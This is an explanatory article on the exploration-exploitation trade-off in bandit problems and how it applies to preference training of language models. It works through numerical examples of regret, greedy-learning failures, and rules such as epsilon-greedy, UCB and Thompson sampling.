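# Exploration and exploitation in learning from human feedback and interaction

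## What does a system that learns from its users have to trade off?

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the exploration–exploitation trade-off as a balance between staying with the option that has worked best so far and trying others that might work better later. Any system that improves from people's reactions faces this trade-off, because people react only to what the system shows them. A news site learns whether readers click on the headline it ran, but not whether they would have clicked on one it held back. Mathematicians have studied the problem since the 1930s. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), its original application was the design of medical trials that produce useful data while harming as few patients as possible. Language models that learn from human judgements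 are a recent example.

### Two styles and 10,000 users

Suppose an assistant can answer in one of two styles. Users accept answers in style A 60% of the time and those in style B 70% of the time, where "accept" might mean clicking a thumbs-up button. The assistant starts without these rates and can estimate them only by answering users one at a time and recording what each one does.

This is a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out differently. Here the learner has two options, which the literature calls "arms". Each user is one round, and the reward is 1 if the user accepts and 0 otherwise. The simplest version assumes that the acceptance rates never change and that each user is a fresh random draw from the same population, though neither assumption is quite true of a real product.

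The problem is hard because the learner gets only bandit feedback, meaning that it observes the reward of the option it chose but not the rewards of the others. In supervised learning, by contrast, a spam filter in training guesses whether an email is spam and then gets the correct label, whatever it guessed. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) explain the difference in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*: a supervised learner receives a complete dataset, while an interactive learner's own decisions determine what data it collects. Their running example is a doctor, who sees how a patient responds to the prescribed treatment but not how that patient would have responded to the alternative.

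Some feedback also reveals something about the options that weren't chosen. An investor who buys one stock can still look up the price of all the rest, and a shop that sells a song at one price learns that the customer would have bought it at any lower price too, as Slivkins points out. When a user rejects an answer in style A, though, the assistant doesn't learn what they would have thought of style B.

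A system exploits when it gives the answer it currently estimates to be best, and explores when it gives another answer to learn about it. Exploring is necessary because early estimates are unreliable. After 20 users in each style, A has more acceptances than B about 20% of the time, by luck, and the two are tied another 10% of the time. After 100 users in each style, A still leads about 6% of the time. A system that always chooses the style with the better record so far can therefore settle on A and never try B again.

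The usual measure of the damage is regret, the total reward lost over all rounds compared with always choosing the best option. Write μ* for the best option's true average reward, T for the number of rounds and μ(a_t) for the true average of the option chosen in round t. Then

R(T) = μ* · T − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)].

If the assistant serves style A to all 10,000 users, its regret is 0.7 × 10,000 − 0.6 × 10,000, or 1,000 lost acceptances. Tossing a coin for every user would lose 500. Giving A to 100 users and B to the remaining 9,900 would lose 10.

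Regret compares results with the best option because raw totals are hard to interpret. Six thousand acceptances is a perfect result if no style does better than 60%, but a poor one if B was available throughout. Regret also uses the true averages, so it ignores the luck of individual users. Nobody running the service can compute it, because the system doesn't know those averages, but it is useful for comparing learning rules in theory and in simulation.

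A common standard is that average regret per round should shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Methods that meet it are called *no-regret learning*. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) applies the standard even where payoffs vary from round to round, and measures regret against the single option that did best in hindsight. A learner that serves A for a few hundred early answers and then stays with B meets the standard. Always serving A does not, because it loses a tenth of an acceptance per user however long the service runs.

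### Adding the request

So far we have treated all users as interchangeable. In practice the assistant receives the user's request before it answers, and the better style may depend on the request. Suppose half of all users ask quick factual questions and accept A 80% of the time and B 60%. The other half want help with long tasks and accept A 40% of the time and B 80%. Overall, users still accept A 60% of the time and B 70%. But an assistant that uses A for quick questions and B for long tasks reaches 80%, which is 1,000 more acceptances per 10,000 users than B alone would get.

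A contextual bandit is a bandit problem in which the learner receives information, called the context, before each choice. A policy is a rule that turns each context into a choice, or into a probability for each possible choice. Slivkins notes that the learner in this setting looks for the best policy rather than one good option, since any single option may be excellent in some contexts and terrible in others.

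With two kinds of request, the assistant needs more evidence, because it has to try both styles on each kind. Real requests rarely recur word for word, so the learner has to generalise by fitting a model that predicts acceptance from the features of a request. Foster and Rakhlin consider the theory of how to do this essentially complete for problems with a single decision per round. They list Uber and Expedia among the companies that run one such algorithm or its exploration rule.

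### From two styles to a language model

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, carry this vocabulary over to language models almost word for word.

| Bandit term | Two-style assistant | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Context | the user's request | the prompt |
| Option | style A or style B | one complete response |
| Policy | the rule for picking a style | the model, which gives each possible response a probability |
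| Reward | accepted or not | how good people find the response |

The translation is a simplification, because a language model writes its response token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and each reply in a conversation affects what the user types next. In standard preference training, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts come from a dataset, the response has no influence on the next prompt, and one reward covers the whole response. Each prompt and response is therefore a single bandit round, though developers can also model a conversation as a longer problem.

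The two cases differ most in the number of options. A learner with two styles can try both many times. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. No one can try them all, and nearly every response a person judges is one that nobody has judged before. The model samples its responses at random from its own probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Sampling alone therefore gives some variety, but only among responses that are already reasonably likely under the model.

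People sometimes score a single response, with a thumbs-up or on a scale from 1 to 5, but more commonly they see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Recognising the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. Lambert adds that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. Bandit theory calls problems with this kind of feedback "dueling bandits". As in other bandit problems, the feedback covers only the responses that were shown.

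### How preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use such judgements to improve a model. It starts with a model that developers have trained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned on example answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Developers keep a frozen copy of this starting model, called the reference model.

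The first step is to collect comparisons, in which the model generates two responses to a prompt and a person picks one. According to Lambert, this stage used about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the template for the field.

The second step needs an assumption about how choices relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response y a numerical reward r and sets the chance that a person prefers the first response to the second at

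P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. When the rewards differ by 1, people choose the response with the higher reward 73% of the time, and this rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. The formula can also be used to estimate the difference in rewards from how often a response wins, so a response that wins 60 comparisons out of 100 has a reward about 0.4 higher than the other's. The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes none of them, and a single reward has no meaning on its own.

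This approximation is convenient, but it gives each response one score for everybody and treats disagreement as noise. Two equally sized groups of raters with opposite tastes produce a 50–50 split, and so do raters who can't tell the responses apart, so the approximation hides the difference between these cases.

Third, developers fit a reward model, usually a language model with its output layer altered to return a single number for a prompt and response. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. This penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen response 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point below. After training on many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score responses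 that no person has read.

In the last step the language model generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. It does not pursue the score alone. The objective is expected reward minus β times KL:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved. It is the average, over the responses that π produces, of the logarithm of π's probability for the response divided by the reference model's. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was contributes a logarithm of 2.3. With β at 0.1 that costs 0.23 units of reward, and with β at 1 it costs the full 2.3.

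The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to one. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and one has a reward 1 higher than the other. The best policy gives the higher-reward response a probability of 73% when β is 1, and more than 99.99% when β is 0.1.

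The KL penalty is useful because the reward model is trained on judgements of responses that the reference model tended to write, and it can be badly wrong about anything else. Liu and colleagues interpret the KL term as a penalty for straying into regions with little training data. These regions exist because feedback is bandit feedback, in which people judge only the answers they are shown, so the reward model's scores are least trustworthy for kinds of answer that nobody has seen. A small β weakens the penalty, which leaves room for new and better answers but also for answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on small β because a model can depart meaningfully from the reference only when β is small.

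Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), do not use a separate reward model. DPO optimises the same KL-penalised objective by training the language model directly on the comparisons. It raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with the reference model as the baseline.

Preference training is now only one stage in building a language model. Lambert's account, updated in September 2026, describes it alongside a growing amount of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Human preference still matters for qualities that a program can't check in this way, such as tone, clarity or the right amount of detail.

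### Offline, online and on-policy

The pipeline above is offline preference training because it collects its comparisons once. In online preference training, developers collect more judgements as the model changes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws this distinction in the same terms. Xie and colleagues describe the fully online version as a loop. In each round, the current model receives a prompt and samples two responses, and a person or another AI system labels the better one. Developers add the new comparison to the dataset, then train on the enlarged dataset to produce the next model.

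Most teams fall somewhere between collecting preference data once and collecting it continuously, more for logistical reasons than theoretical ones. Lambert describes developers buying human preference data on contract, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks and a price of around $500,000 for a smaller deal. Annotation companies schedule their workers weeks ahead. A team that buys data this way can refresh it a handful of times. Meta's Llama 2, which went through 14 rounds of data collection, is a thorough example.

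In reinforcement learning, on-policy data strictly means the responses that the current version of the model generates for each training update. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from a recent, related model.

Training can be on-policy throughout and still be offline with respect to human feedback. In the last step of the standard pipeline, the model trains on responses it has just written, which is on-policy in the strict sense. But a reward model scores those responses, and the human judgements it was trained on may be months old. Since no person has seen the new responses, the model learns nothing new about what people want.

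### What a trial answer costs

Regret, as defined above, counts the learner's shortfall in every round, which is sometimes the wrong measure. If a company pays raters to compare answers and releases the model only afterwards, a poor trial answer harms nobody, because only the raters see it and they are paid the same either way. Each comparison takes time and money, and what matters is how good the model is at the end.

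Bandit theory uses a different measure for each case. Cumulative regret is the total loss over all rounds. Simple regret is how far the final recommendation falls short of the best option. In the running example, simple regret is 0.1 if the assistant finally recommends A and zero if it recommends B, regardless of its earlier choices. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proved that with a finite number of options, the smaller a learner's cumulative regret, the larger its simple regret must be.

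An assistant that gives A to 5,000 users and B to the other 5,000 loses 500 acceptances and ends up practically certain that B is better. One that gives A to only 50 of the 10,000 users loses just 5, but its estimate for A is so rough that A has about an 8% chance of looking better than B at the end. With paid raters, the first plan is safer and its lost acceptances leave no user dissatisfied, though stopping well before 10,000 comparisons would cost less. With live users, those losses are 500 occasions when B would have satisfied someone and A did not.

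Liu and colleagues apply the same division to language models. When a company serves a model to the public and keeps training it on users' preferences, the quality of every response matters. When it hires annotators, it aims to reach a good model with as few labels as possible, and the trial responses can be bad so long as they are informative. With public users, a comparison puts both responses in front of the user. Liu and colleagues therefore define the loss in a round as the gap in quality between the best possible response and the average of the two shown, so pairing the best response with a poor one still incurs a loss of half the difference between them. They observe that ChatGPT, which sometimes asks its users to choose between two answers, maintains the quality of both.

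Their experiments suggest that the distinction matters in practice. They trained models to summarise text, with a reward model standing in for the human judge, and compared three ways of choosing which pair of responses to submit for judgement. Picking two responses that both looked good gave the best quality during training. Picking the pair whose comparison was most uncertain gave the worst quality during training, but improved the final model faster than picking two good-looking responses did. Pairing one response that looked good with one chosen for how much the comparison would reveal improved the final model fastest. Because the judge was simulated, quality during training is only a stand-in for what live users would have put up with.

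Many products now ask users for a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers during ordinary use. Lambert notes that some developers train future models on this feedback, while others use it only to compare existing models. Either way, the user who gets the weaker answer came for help and, unlike a rater, isn't paid to read it.

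## What goes wrong if the system always gives the answer it thinks best?

A greedy learner always gives the answer that looks best on its current estimates and never explores on purpose. It can settle on the wrong answer and keep giving it for as long as it runs. The approach still appeals to people who run services, because it never knowingly gives users a weaker answer as a test. It is also easier to build. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) points out that experimenting on users takes extra engineering and the agreement of many people in a company.

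### One unlucky trial

Suppose the assistant whose users accept style A 60% of the time and style B 70% of the time tries each style once, then always uses the one with the higher average, tossing a coin when they tie. The probability that B fails its trial and A succeeds is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. B's average is then zero, while A's can fall but never reach zero, because A already has one success. The assistant therefore never shows B again, however many users it serves.

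The system can also get stuck with A after other unlucky starts. If both trials fail (probability 0.12), the styles stay tied at zero until one of them succeeds, and that one then leads for good. A succeeds first 46% of the time, which brings the total chance of getting stuck to about 0.235. B can also lose its place after both styles succeed in their first trials. If B fails its next trial, its average drops to 50%, and A takes over with one success out of one. A then has a one in three chance of keeping its average above 50% forever.

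The 0.18 case alone accounts for an average loss of 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018 acceptances per user, or 180 for every 10,000 users and 18,000 for every million. The average loss per user never shrinks, so the rule fails the no-regret standard.

Serving more users doesn't fix the mistake, because the assistant only collects data on the styles it shows. If it overrates a style, it shows that style often, and the new data brings the average down towards the truth. If it underrates a style, it stops showing it, and the estimate stops changing. B can recover from mild bad luck. If its average freezes at 65%, A's average will eventually settle near 60%, and the assistant will show B again. If B's average freezes below 60%, the assistant returns to B only if a run of bad results pulls A's average below B's.

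The assistant can't detect the problem from its own data. Its estimate for A becomes very accurate, and its predictions about the answers it gives come true. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo call the alternative world that the learner has mistaken for the real one a *decoy*. In a decoy, an option that is actually inferior is the best one, and it has exactly the same reward as in the real world. For example, a world where users accept A 60% of the time and B 50% of the time is a decoy for the real one, and no amount of data on A can distinguish the two because users accept A equally often in both.

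### More early data and more hopeful users

One trial per style is an exaggerated example, but greedy learning can also fail after a longer trial period. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved the first general results on how often it fails. The paper's motivating example is online reviews. Customers arrive one at a time, read the earlier reviews, choose one of two products, leave a review and never return. Each customer wants the best product for themselves and has no interest in producing information for later customers. If they all pick the product with the higher average rating, the crowd behaves exactly like a greedy learner.

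The model also allows for customers who are hopeful or wary. After n reviews, a customer may value a product at any number within √(η/n) of its average rating. The parameter η (eta) sets how far people stray from the average. With η = 1, the margin is 0.2 after 25 reviews and 0.1 after 100, and it contains the product's true average at least 73% of the time. Setting η to zero gives the greedy learner. An optimist uses the top of the range and a pessimist the bottom. (Papers on preference training sometimes write η for 1/β, the inverse of the KL penalty's strength. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

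Under mild technical conditions, the probability that nearly all customers end up with the worse product is at least e^(−O(η)). The O hides a constant, so the formula does not give a percentage. This lower bound shrinks quickly as customers allow for more uncertainty, but it does not shrink as more customers arrive. Expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of customers, while for the best algorithms it grows only with the logarithm of that number. Going from 10,000 customers to a million multiplies expected regret by 100, compared with 1.5 for the best algorithms.

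For greedy customers, a larger stock of early reviews helps surprisingly little at first. The obvious way to fail is for every early trial of the better option to go badly. For style B the chance of that is 0.3 after one trial and about six in a million after ten. Banihashem and colleagues showed that a much likelier route exists. Two things have to happen:

- the better option's early average comes out somewhat too low;
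- the worse option's average never drops below that level afterwards.

These events depend on the rewards of different options, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply. When the true gap between the options is small, the product falls only in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of early trials of each option. A hundred times as many trials cuts the risk by a factor of about ten. For a gap of 0.1, as between styles A and B, this slow decline lasts until roughly 100 trials of each style, after which the risk falls exponentially. A long enough trial period works, but it is exploration, and the length needed depends on the gap, which nobody knows in advance.

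Correct prior beliefs don't remove the problem. Suppose an assistant starts with no data, and the true acceptance rates of A and B are drawn at random from the distribution it assumes. Suppose also that A's rate is 0.1 higher than B's on average under that distribution. Banihashem and colleagues proved that a greedy assistant then has at least a 10% chance of never trying B.

The expected lead of A over B changes as data on A come in, but on average it stays at 0.1. The assistant tries B only when the lead has dropped to zero or below. If that were certain to happen, the average could not be 0.1. Since the lead can never exceed 1, the chance that it never drops that far must be at least 0.1. This proof holds even when results for A carry information about B. In some of the cases where the assistant never tries B, B is the better style, and unless the prior nearly rules those cases out, regret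 again grows in proportion to the number of users.

Pessimism makes no difference to the result. Wary customers fail about as often as those who go by the plain average, however wary they are. Optimism does help, because an optimist gives the benefit of the doubt to whichever option has the fewest reviews. And only some of the customers need to be optimists. If a fraction q of them are, regret is at most of the order of

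T · e^(−Ω(η)) + η/q,

where T is the number of customers and Ω hides another constant. (The formula leaves out factors that depend on the gap between the options.) With one optimist in twenty, the second term is twenty times what it would be if everyone were an optimist, but it doesn't grow with T. The first term does grow with T, though it shrinks exponentially as the optimists become more hopeful. The optimists keep trying the better product, their reviews accumulate, and everybody else then follows the evidence. UCB, a standard exploring algorithm, amounts to a population made up entirely of extreme optimists.

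Banihashem and colleagues also simulated groups of 1,000 customers with a gap of 0.1 between the options, the same as between A and B, and with a gap of 0.02. Failure rates were substantial in both cases, though lower when customers were more optimistic. Failures still occurred in runs of 10,000 customers.

### Do users explore enough by themselves?

The customers in that model choose only once, but people who use an assistant often try several times. They have a selfish reason to experiment, since what they discover on the first try can help on the next. If millions of users each explore a little for their own benefit, their combined exploration might be enough for everyone.

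Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, tested this idea mathematically, with people re-prompting an AI as one of their motivating examples. Each user now makes a short series of decisions, called an episode, after seeing the results of all earlier users. What the user gets out of it depends on the task:

- The sum of the rewards matters when every result is useful, as with many separate pieces of code.
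- The maximum matters when one good result is enough, as with several drafts of a CV.
- The minimum matters when a single mistake is unacceptable, as when an employer uses AI to screen applications and must treat every applicant fairly.

Collective learning still fails with positive probability in all three cases, for any fixed number of tries per user. When it fails, one option is clearly better, but users together try it only a few times and then never again. Expected regret again grows in proportion to the number of users.

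Users give up on the better option because exploring has to improve results within the same episode. Suppose each user makes three attempts, and a long record puts the acceptance rate for style A at 60%. Style B is actually better, but it has failed twice. If every acceptance rate for B seemed equally likely at the start, the sensible estimate is now 25%. Two successes in a row would raise it only to 50%, which is still below A. A user with three attempts therefore has no reason to start with B, and neither does the next user, who sees the same record. It might take ten good results to restore B's reputation, and no single user benefits from making the attempts needed to get them.

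The result assumes that there are two main options, although it extends to larger sets in which two options look much better than the rest at first. It also assumes that everyone sees the shared history, or at least the average and the number of tries for each option, and that users reason perfectly about uncertainty, starting from beliefs of a standard mathematical form. Each try takes a little time or effort, and users may stop early. The theorem guarantees a minimum probability of failure, but this minimum shrinks exponentially as episodes get longer, and how the true probability changes is an open question. The theorem therefore shows that self-interested exploration can't be relied on, but not how often it fails.

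The assumption about cost matters. Learning would succeed if tries had no cost, users could not stop early, and only the best result counted. A user who already had a good draft would then have no preference between the styles for the remaining tries, so they would pick at random and sometimes choose the neglected one. The cost represents the fact that most people stop once they have a good draft.

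Another obstacle in a chat service is that the system chooses the answer and users can only ask for a different one, which they often do. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), where participants reported how their own conversations went, 61.5% of conversations had at least one follow-up prompt. Those conversations failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single-prompt conversations, so many of the follow-ups were probably attempts to fix a conversation that was going badly.

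When something goes wrong, most users seem to try to repair the answer they were given. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, found that users tried to address the misunderstanding directly in 72.9% of the conversations where something went wrong. They started again in only 0.8%, although that figure leaves out people who closed the chat and opened a new one. In a creative assistant described in *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026), people who reworded a request in the chat mostly wanted to adjust the output they had, for example by asking the assistant to "make it bluer". Such follow-ups improve one answer but reveal little about very different answers that the user never saw.

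Some users do ask for a fresh attempt. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) examined about 108,000 pairs of consecutive requests to a code-editing tool and found that in about 22,000 of them, the developer sent the identical prompt again within ten minutes. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a user who repeated a request and added only the word "Best". Such a retry suggests that the first answer disappointed the user, but it doesn't show what would be better. The system has to come up with an alternative, and a greedy system gives another answer in style A.

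### When greedy learning works

The case against greedy learning is weaker when users differ from one another. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, had an ethical reason to look for such cases, since exploring in lending, parole or drug trials means knowingly treating one person worse for the benefit of others. They assumed that the expected reward is linear (a weighted sum of measured features) and that the features vary at random by at least a small amount.

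If all the options share one set of weights, the greedy learner succeeds without any initial data, because every result helps to estimate those weights, whichever option produced it. Regret then grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many users produce about twice the loss. The loss is larger when the features vary less.

If each option has its own weights, the learner needs a "warm start" of a few results for each option, and the number needed doesn't depend on how long the system will run. Without a warm start, regret grows in proportion to time in some simple cases. Variety among users ensures that the estimate for an option improves whenever the learner shows that option, but the learner may never show it.

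Suppose acceptance of B rises steadily with task length. An assistant may underrate B on short questions and still estimate that B is better on very long tasks. It then uses B for those tasks, and the results correct its estimate of the whole line, including the part for short questions. The assistant has explored B while giving every user the answer that looked best for them. If it instead estimates that B is worse at every length, it never shows B and never gets the results that would correct its estimate.

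Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved a similar result for two options. They showed that greedy learning matches the best possible growth rate of regret if, however a linear rule splits the users into two groups, the users within each group still differ from one another in every respect that affects the reward.

A greedy method also did well in tests on real data. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) turned a large collection of supervised-learning datasets into bandit problems and compared the leading methods. A greedy baseline came a "surprisingly close second". According to Bastani and colleagues, it beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of the 524 datasets.

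Greedy learning can also succeed when there are many good options. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) considered problems in which the number of options is at least the square root of the number of rounds, such as 100 options for 10,000 users. If acceptance rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about ten of the 100 options have rates above 90%. The learner tries each option once, then always chooses the option with the highest average so far. A few of the ten will be unlucky early on and be dropped, but others will start well and keep doing well, while weak options that started well will soon be dropped. In simulations this beat UCB, which wasted rounds on checking poor options. Restricting the greedy learner to a random subset of the options improved it further, and it then beat every other method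 in the comparison. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor and Louëdec, 2021) reached a similar conclusion for continuous and infinite sets of options, and found that greedy learning's relative disadvantage is smaller over short periods. Greedy learners often miss the very best option, but the loss is small when many others are nearly as good.

A known relationship between the options can also help. Suppose the assistant's designers know that the acceptance rates of A and B add up to 130%. Serving A for long enough shows that its rate is 60%, which implies that B's is 70%, so the assistant switches to B without having explored. It would also switch if the designers knew only that one of the two styles has a rate of 70%.

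Slivkins and colleagues turned this observation into an exact test. A problem is *self-identifiable* if, for every inferior option, learning its true reward is enough to prove it inferior, given what is already known about the problem's structure. Equivalently, the problem has no decoy. When there are finitely many possible reward patterns, greedy learning succeeds from any starting data if and only if the problem is self-identifiable. Otherwise, it has some chance, possibly tiny, of getting stuck forever.

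Slivkins and colleagues also proved that any algorithm succeeds on a self-identifiable problem if it avoids options that it has already shown to be inferior. Greedy learning's success on these problems is therefore less impressive, because the problems are easy. Most standard problems without contexts are not self-identifiable, and almost every instance has a decoy. With contexts, whether greedy learning succeeds depends on the structure of the rewards. It succeeds if rewards are linear and users are varied. But if the designers know only that similar requests get similar rewards, it can get stuck in almost every instance, however varied the users are.

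### Which of these conditions does a chat service meet?

Variety among users is the easiest condition to accept, since people ask a chat service about almost everything. But variety helps only if the learner can apply what it learns from one kind of request to all the others, as a linear formula does. A reward model built on a language model does generalise between requests, perhaps much better than a rule that relies on similarity alone. Nobody has shown that it generalises reliably enough for these theorems to apply, particularly when few people have judged a given kind of answer.

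A chat service also has a warm start for familiar kinds of answer, because its developers have trained it on many thousands of comparisons. It has no such start for new kinds of answer, where exploration can help most.

The number of good options depends on what counts as an option. An ordinary question has a huge number of good answers that differ only in wording, so it hardly matters if the system overlooks most of them. Broader choices have far fewer options, as when an assistant that receives a long task can mainly either start work at once or first ask what the user wants. If early users happened to dislike being asked, a greedy system could permanently stop asking.

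Known structure is the condition a chat service is least likely to meet. If a system answers a checkable mathematics problem correctly 60% of the time, we know it could do better, because the problem has a correct answer. We don't know the maximum success rate for tone or clarity, so if users accept 60% of the answers in one style, that could be the best any style can achieve or well below it.

An operator who can't tell in advance whether greedy learning will work can still watch for signs of failure. Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm starts greedily and repeatedly tests whether the data on each option are varied enough for its estimates to improve at the proper rate. If they are not, it switches to a standard exploring algorithm. In their simulations, Greedy-First explored less than the standard methods and outperformed them, even when users were not varied enough for a purely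 greedy algorithm to be safe. A failed test also identifies the neglected option, so the operator can choose between trying it on some users and dropping it deliberately.

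## How little exploration can a learner get away with?

A learner must sometimes give an answer that currently looks worse, or it can get stuck as a greedy learner can. Four standard rules determine when to do so in different ways. Suppose there are only two styles, and users accept A 60% of the time and B 70%. Even then, the rules differ widely in how many acceptances they lose.

### Random trials

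The simplest rule is ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy). With probability ε the assistant picks a style at random, and otherwise it uses the style with the better average so far. If ε is 10%, one user in ten gets a random style, and half of those users get A. Over 10,000 users, the assistant picks A at random about 500 times and loses about 50 acceptances as a result. It loses a few more early on, while A leads by luck.

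This rule can't get stuck on the worse style, because it keeps trying both. But the trials never become rarer, however strong the evidence against A. Over a million users, these trials lose 5,000 acceptances, so a fixed ε fails the no-regret standard.

The obvious fix is to lower ε over time. Slivkins analyses a schedule in which ε shrinks roughly as 1/t^(1/3), where t is the round number. Regret over T rounds then grows at most as T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, whatever the gap between the options. If ε is exactly 1/t^(1/3), the random trials in our example would lose about 35 acceptances over 10,000 users and about 750 over a million.

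Reducing ε faster works better, but the designers need to know more in advance. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a schedule that sets ε to K/(d²t), where K is the number of options and d is a number smaller than the gap between the best option and the next best. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of T. For two styles and a d just under 0.1, ε is about 200/t, so the first 200 users all get a random style, while the 10,000th has a 2% chance of getting one. Setting d to 0.05, to be safe, quadruples ε in later rounds. If d is larger than the gap, the guarantee no longer holds. The designers therefore need a good estimate of the gap before the assistant has learned which style is better.

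Random trials also ignore what the learner already knows about the weaker options. For this reason, *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), which uses the standard rules as baselines for language models, calls ε-greedy "fundamentally inefficient". If ε is tuned only to the number of rounds, ε-greedy does no better when the options are easy to tell apart.

### A trial period

Many companies use a different rule, explore-then-commit, when they run an A/B test. They try each option a fixed number of times, then use the winner for everyone else.

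Suppose the assistant tries each style on 250 users and then serves 9,500 more. It loses 25 acceptances during the trial. It also has about a 0.9% chance of picking A, the wrong style, which adds an average loss of about 9, for a total of 34. With 100 users per style, it would lose about 77 in total, mostly because it would pick the wrong style more often. With 1,000 per style, it would almost never pick the wrong one, but it would lose 100 acceptances during the trial.

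The right trial length depends on the gap between the two acceptance rates and on the number of users still to come. If the service went on to serve a million users, the 250-user trial would lose more than 900 acceptances on average, because a wrong choice would affect many more users. If B's acceptance rate were only 62%, the same trial would pick A about a third of the time.

A designer who doesn't know the gap can still choose a length that is safe for any gap. After N trials of each style, both averages are almost certainly within √(2 ln T / N) of the truth. If the trial picks the wrong style, the two true rates must therefore be close, and each later mistake costs little. As Slivkins shows, total regret is at most of the order of

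N + T · √(ln T / N).

A longer trial increases the first term and reduces the second. The two terms balance when N is about T^(2/3) · (ln T)^(1/3), or roughly 970 users per style for 10,000 users. In our example, that trial loses about 97 acceptances, nearly three times as many as the trial designed for a gap of 0.1.

Ending the trial as soon as the evidence is clear reduces the disadvantage of committing, but doesn't remove it. A style that did well in the trial may disappoint later, and a learner that has committed can't switch. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) proves that with two options, normally distributed rewards and an unknown gap between their averages, even the best rule that commits after a trial eventually has twice the regret of a rule that can keep switching.

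There is also a statistical reason. A trial gives both styles the same number of users, so both averages are equally imprecise. A learner that favours B early estimates B's rate precisely while giving users the better answer, and the main uncertainty left is A's rate.

### Upper confidence bounds

The upper confidence bound rule, UCB, gives each option the benefit of the doubt. In round t it calculates an index for every option and chooses the highest:

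index(a) = average reward of a + √(2 ln t / n(a)),

where n(a) is the number of times the learner has tried option a. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks with every trial of the option and grows slowly while the learner neglects it.

Suppose that after 1,000 users, A averages 60% over 240 trials and B averages 70% over 760. A's index is 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B's is 0.70 + 0.135 = 0.835, so the next user gets A. With the same averages but 260 trials of A and 740 of B, the indices are about 0.831 and 0.837, so the next user gets B.

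UCB also recovers from the unlucky start that permanently traps a greedy learner. If A succeeds in its first trial and B fails, B's average is zero but its bonus is large. UCB tries B again by round seven, even if A succeeds every time.

The rule requires the range of possible rewards, here 0 to 1, but not the gap or the number of future users. If we hold both averages at their true values, the formula implies about 880 trials of A in the first 10,000 rounds, for a loss of nearly 90 acceptances. After a million rounds, the loss is about 250.

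These losses are fairly high because the bonus is large enough to work for any rewards between 0 and 1. A refinement called KL-UCB uses tighter bounds. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, its regret grows at the slowest possible rate when rewards are yes or no.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is the oldest of the four rules. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials. The learner represents its beliefs about each option's acceptance rate as a probability distribution, draws one rate from each distribution, and chooses the option with the highest draw.

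The calculation is simple for yes-or-no rewards. If every acceptance rate seems equally likely at the start, then after s acceptances and f rejections the belief about a style's acceptance rate is a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, a curve over the rates from 0 to 1 that narrows as data accumulate. Suppose users have accepted A in 6 of 10 trials and B in 2 of 5. The belief about A is then Beta(7, 5), with a mean of 58%, and the belief about B is Beta(3, 4), with a mean of 43%.

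A greedy learner would choose A. Thompson sampling might draw 0.55 for A and 0.61 for B, and so show B. If the user accepts it, the belief about B becomes Beta(4, 4) and its mean rises to 50%. If the user rejects it, the belief becomes Beta(3, 5) and its mean falls to 37.5%. The learner then makes new draws for the next user.

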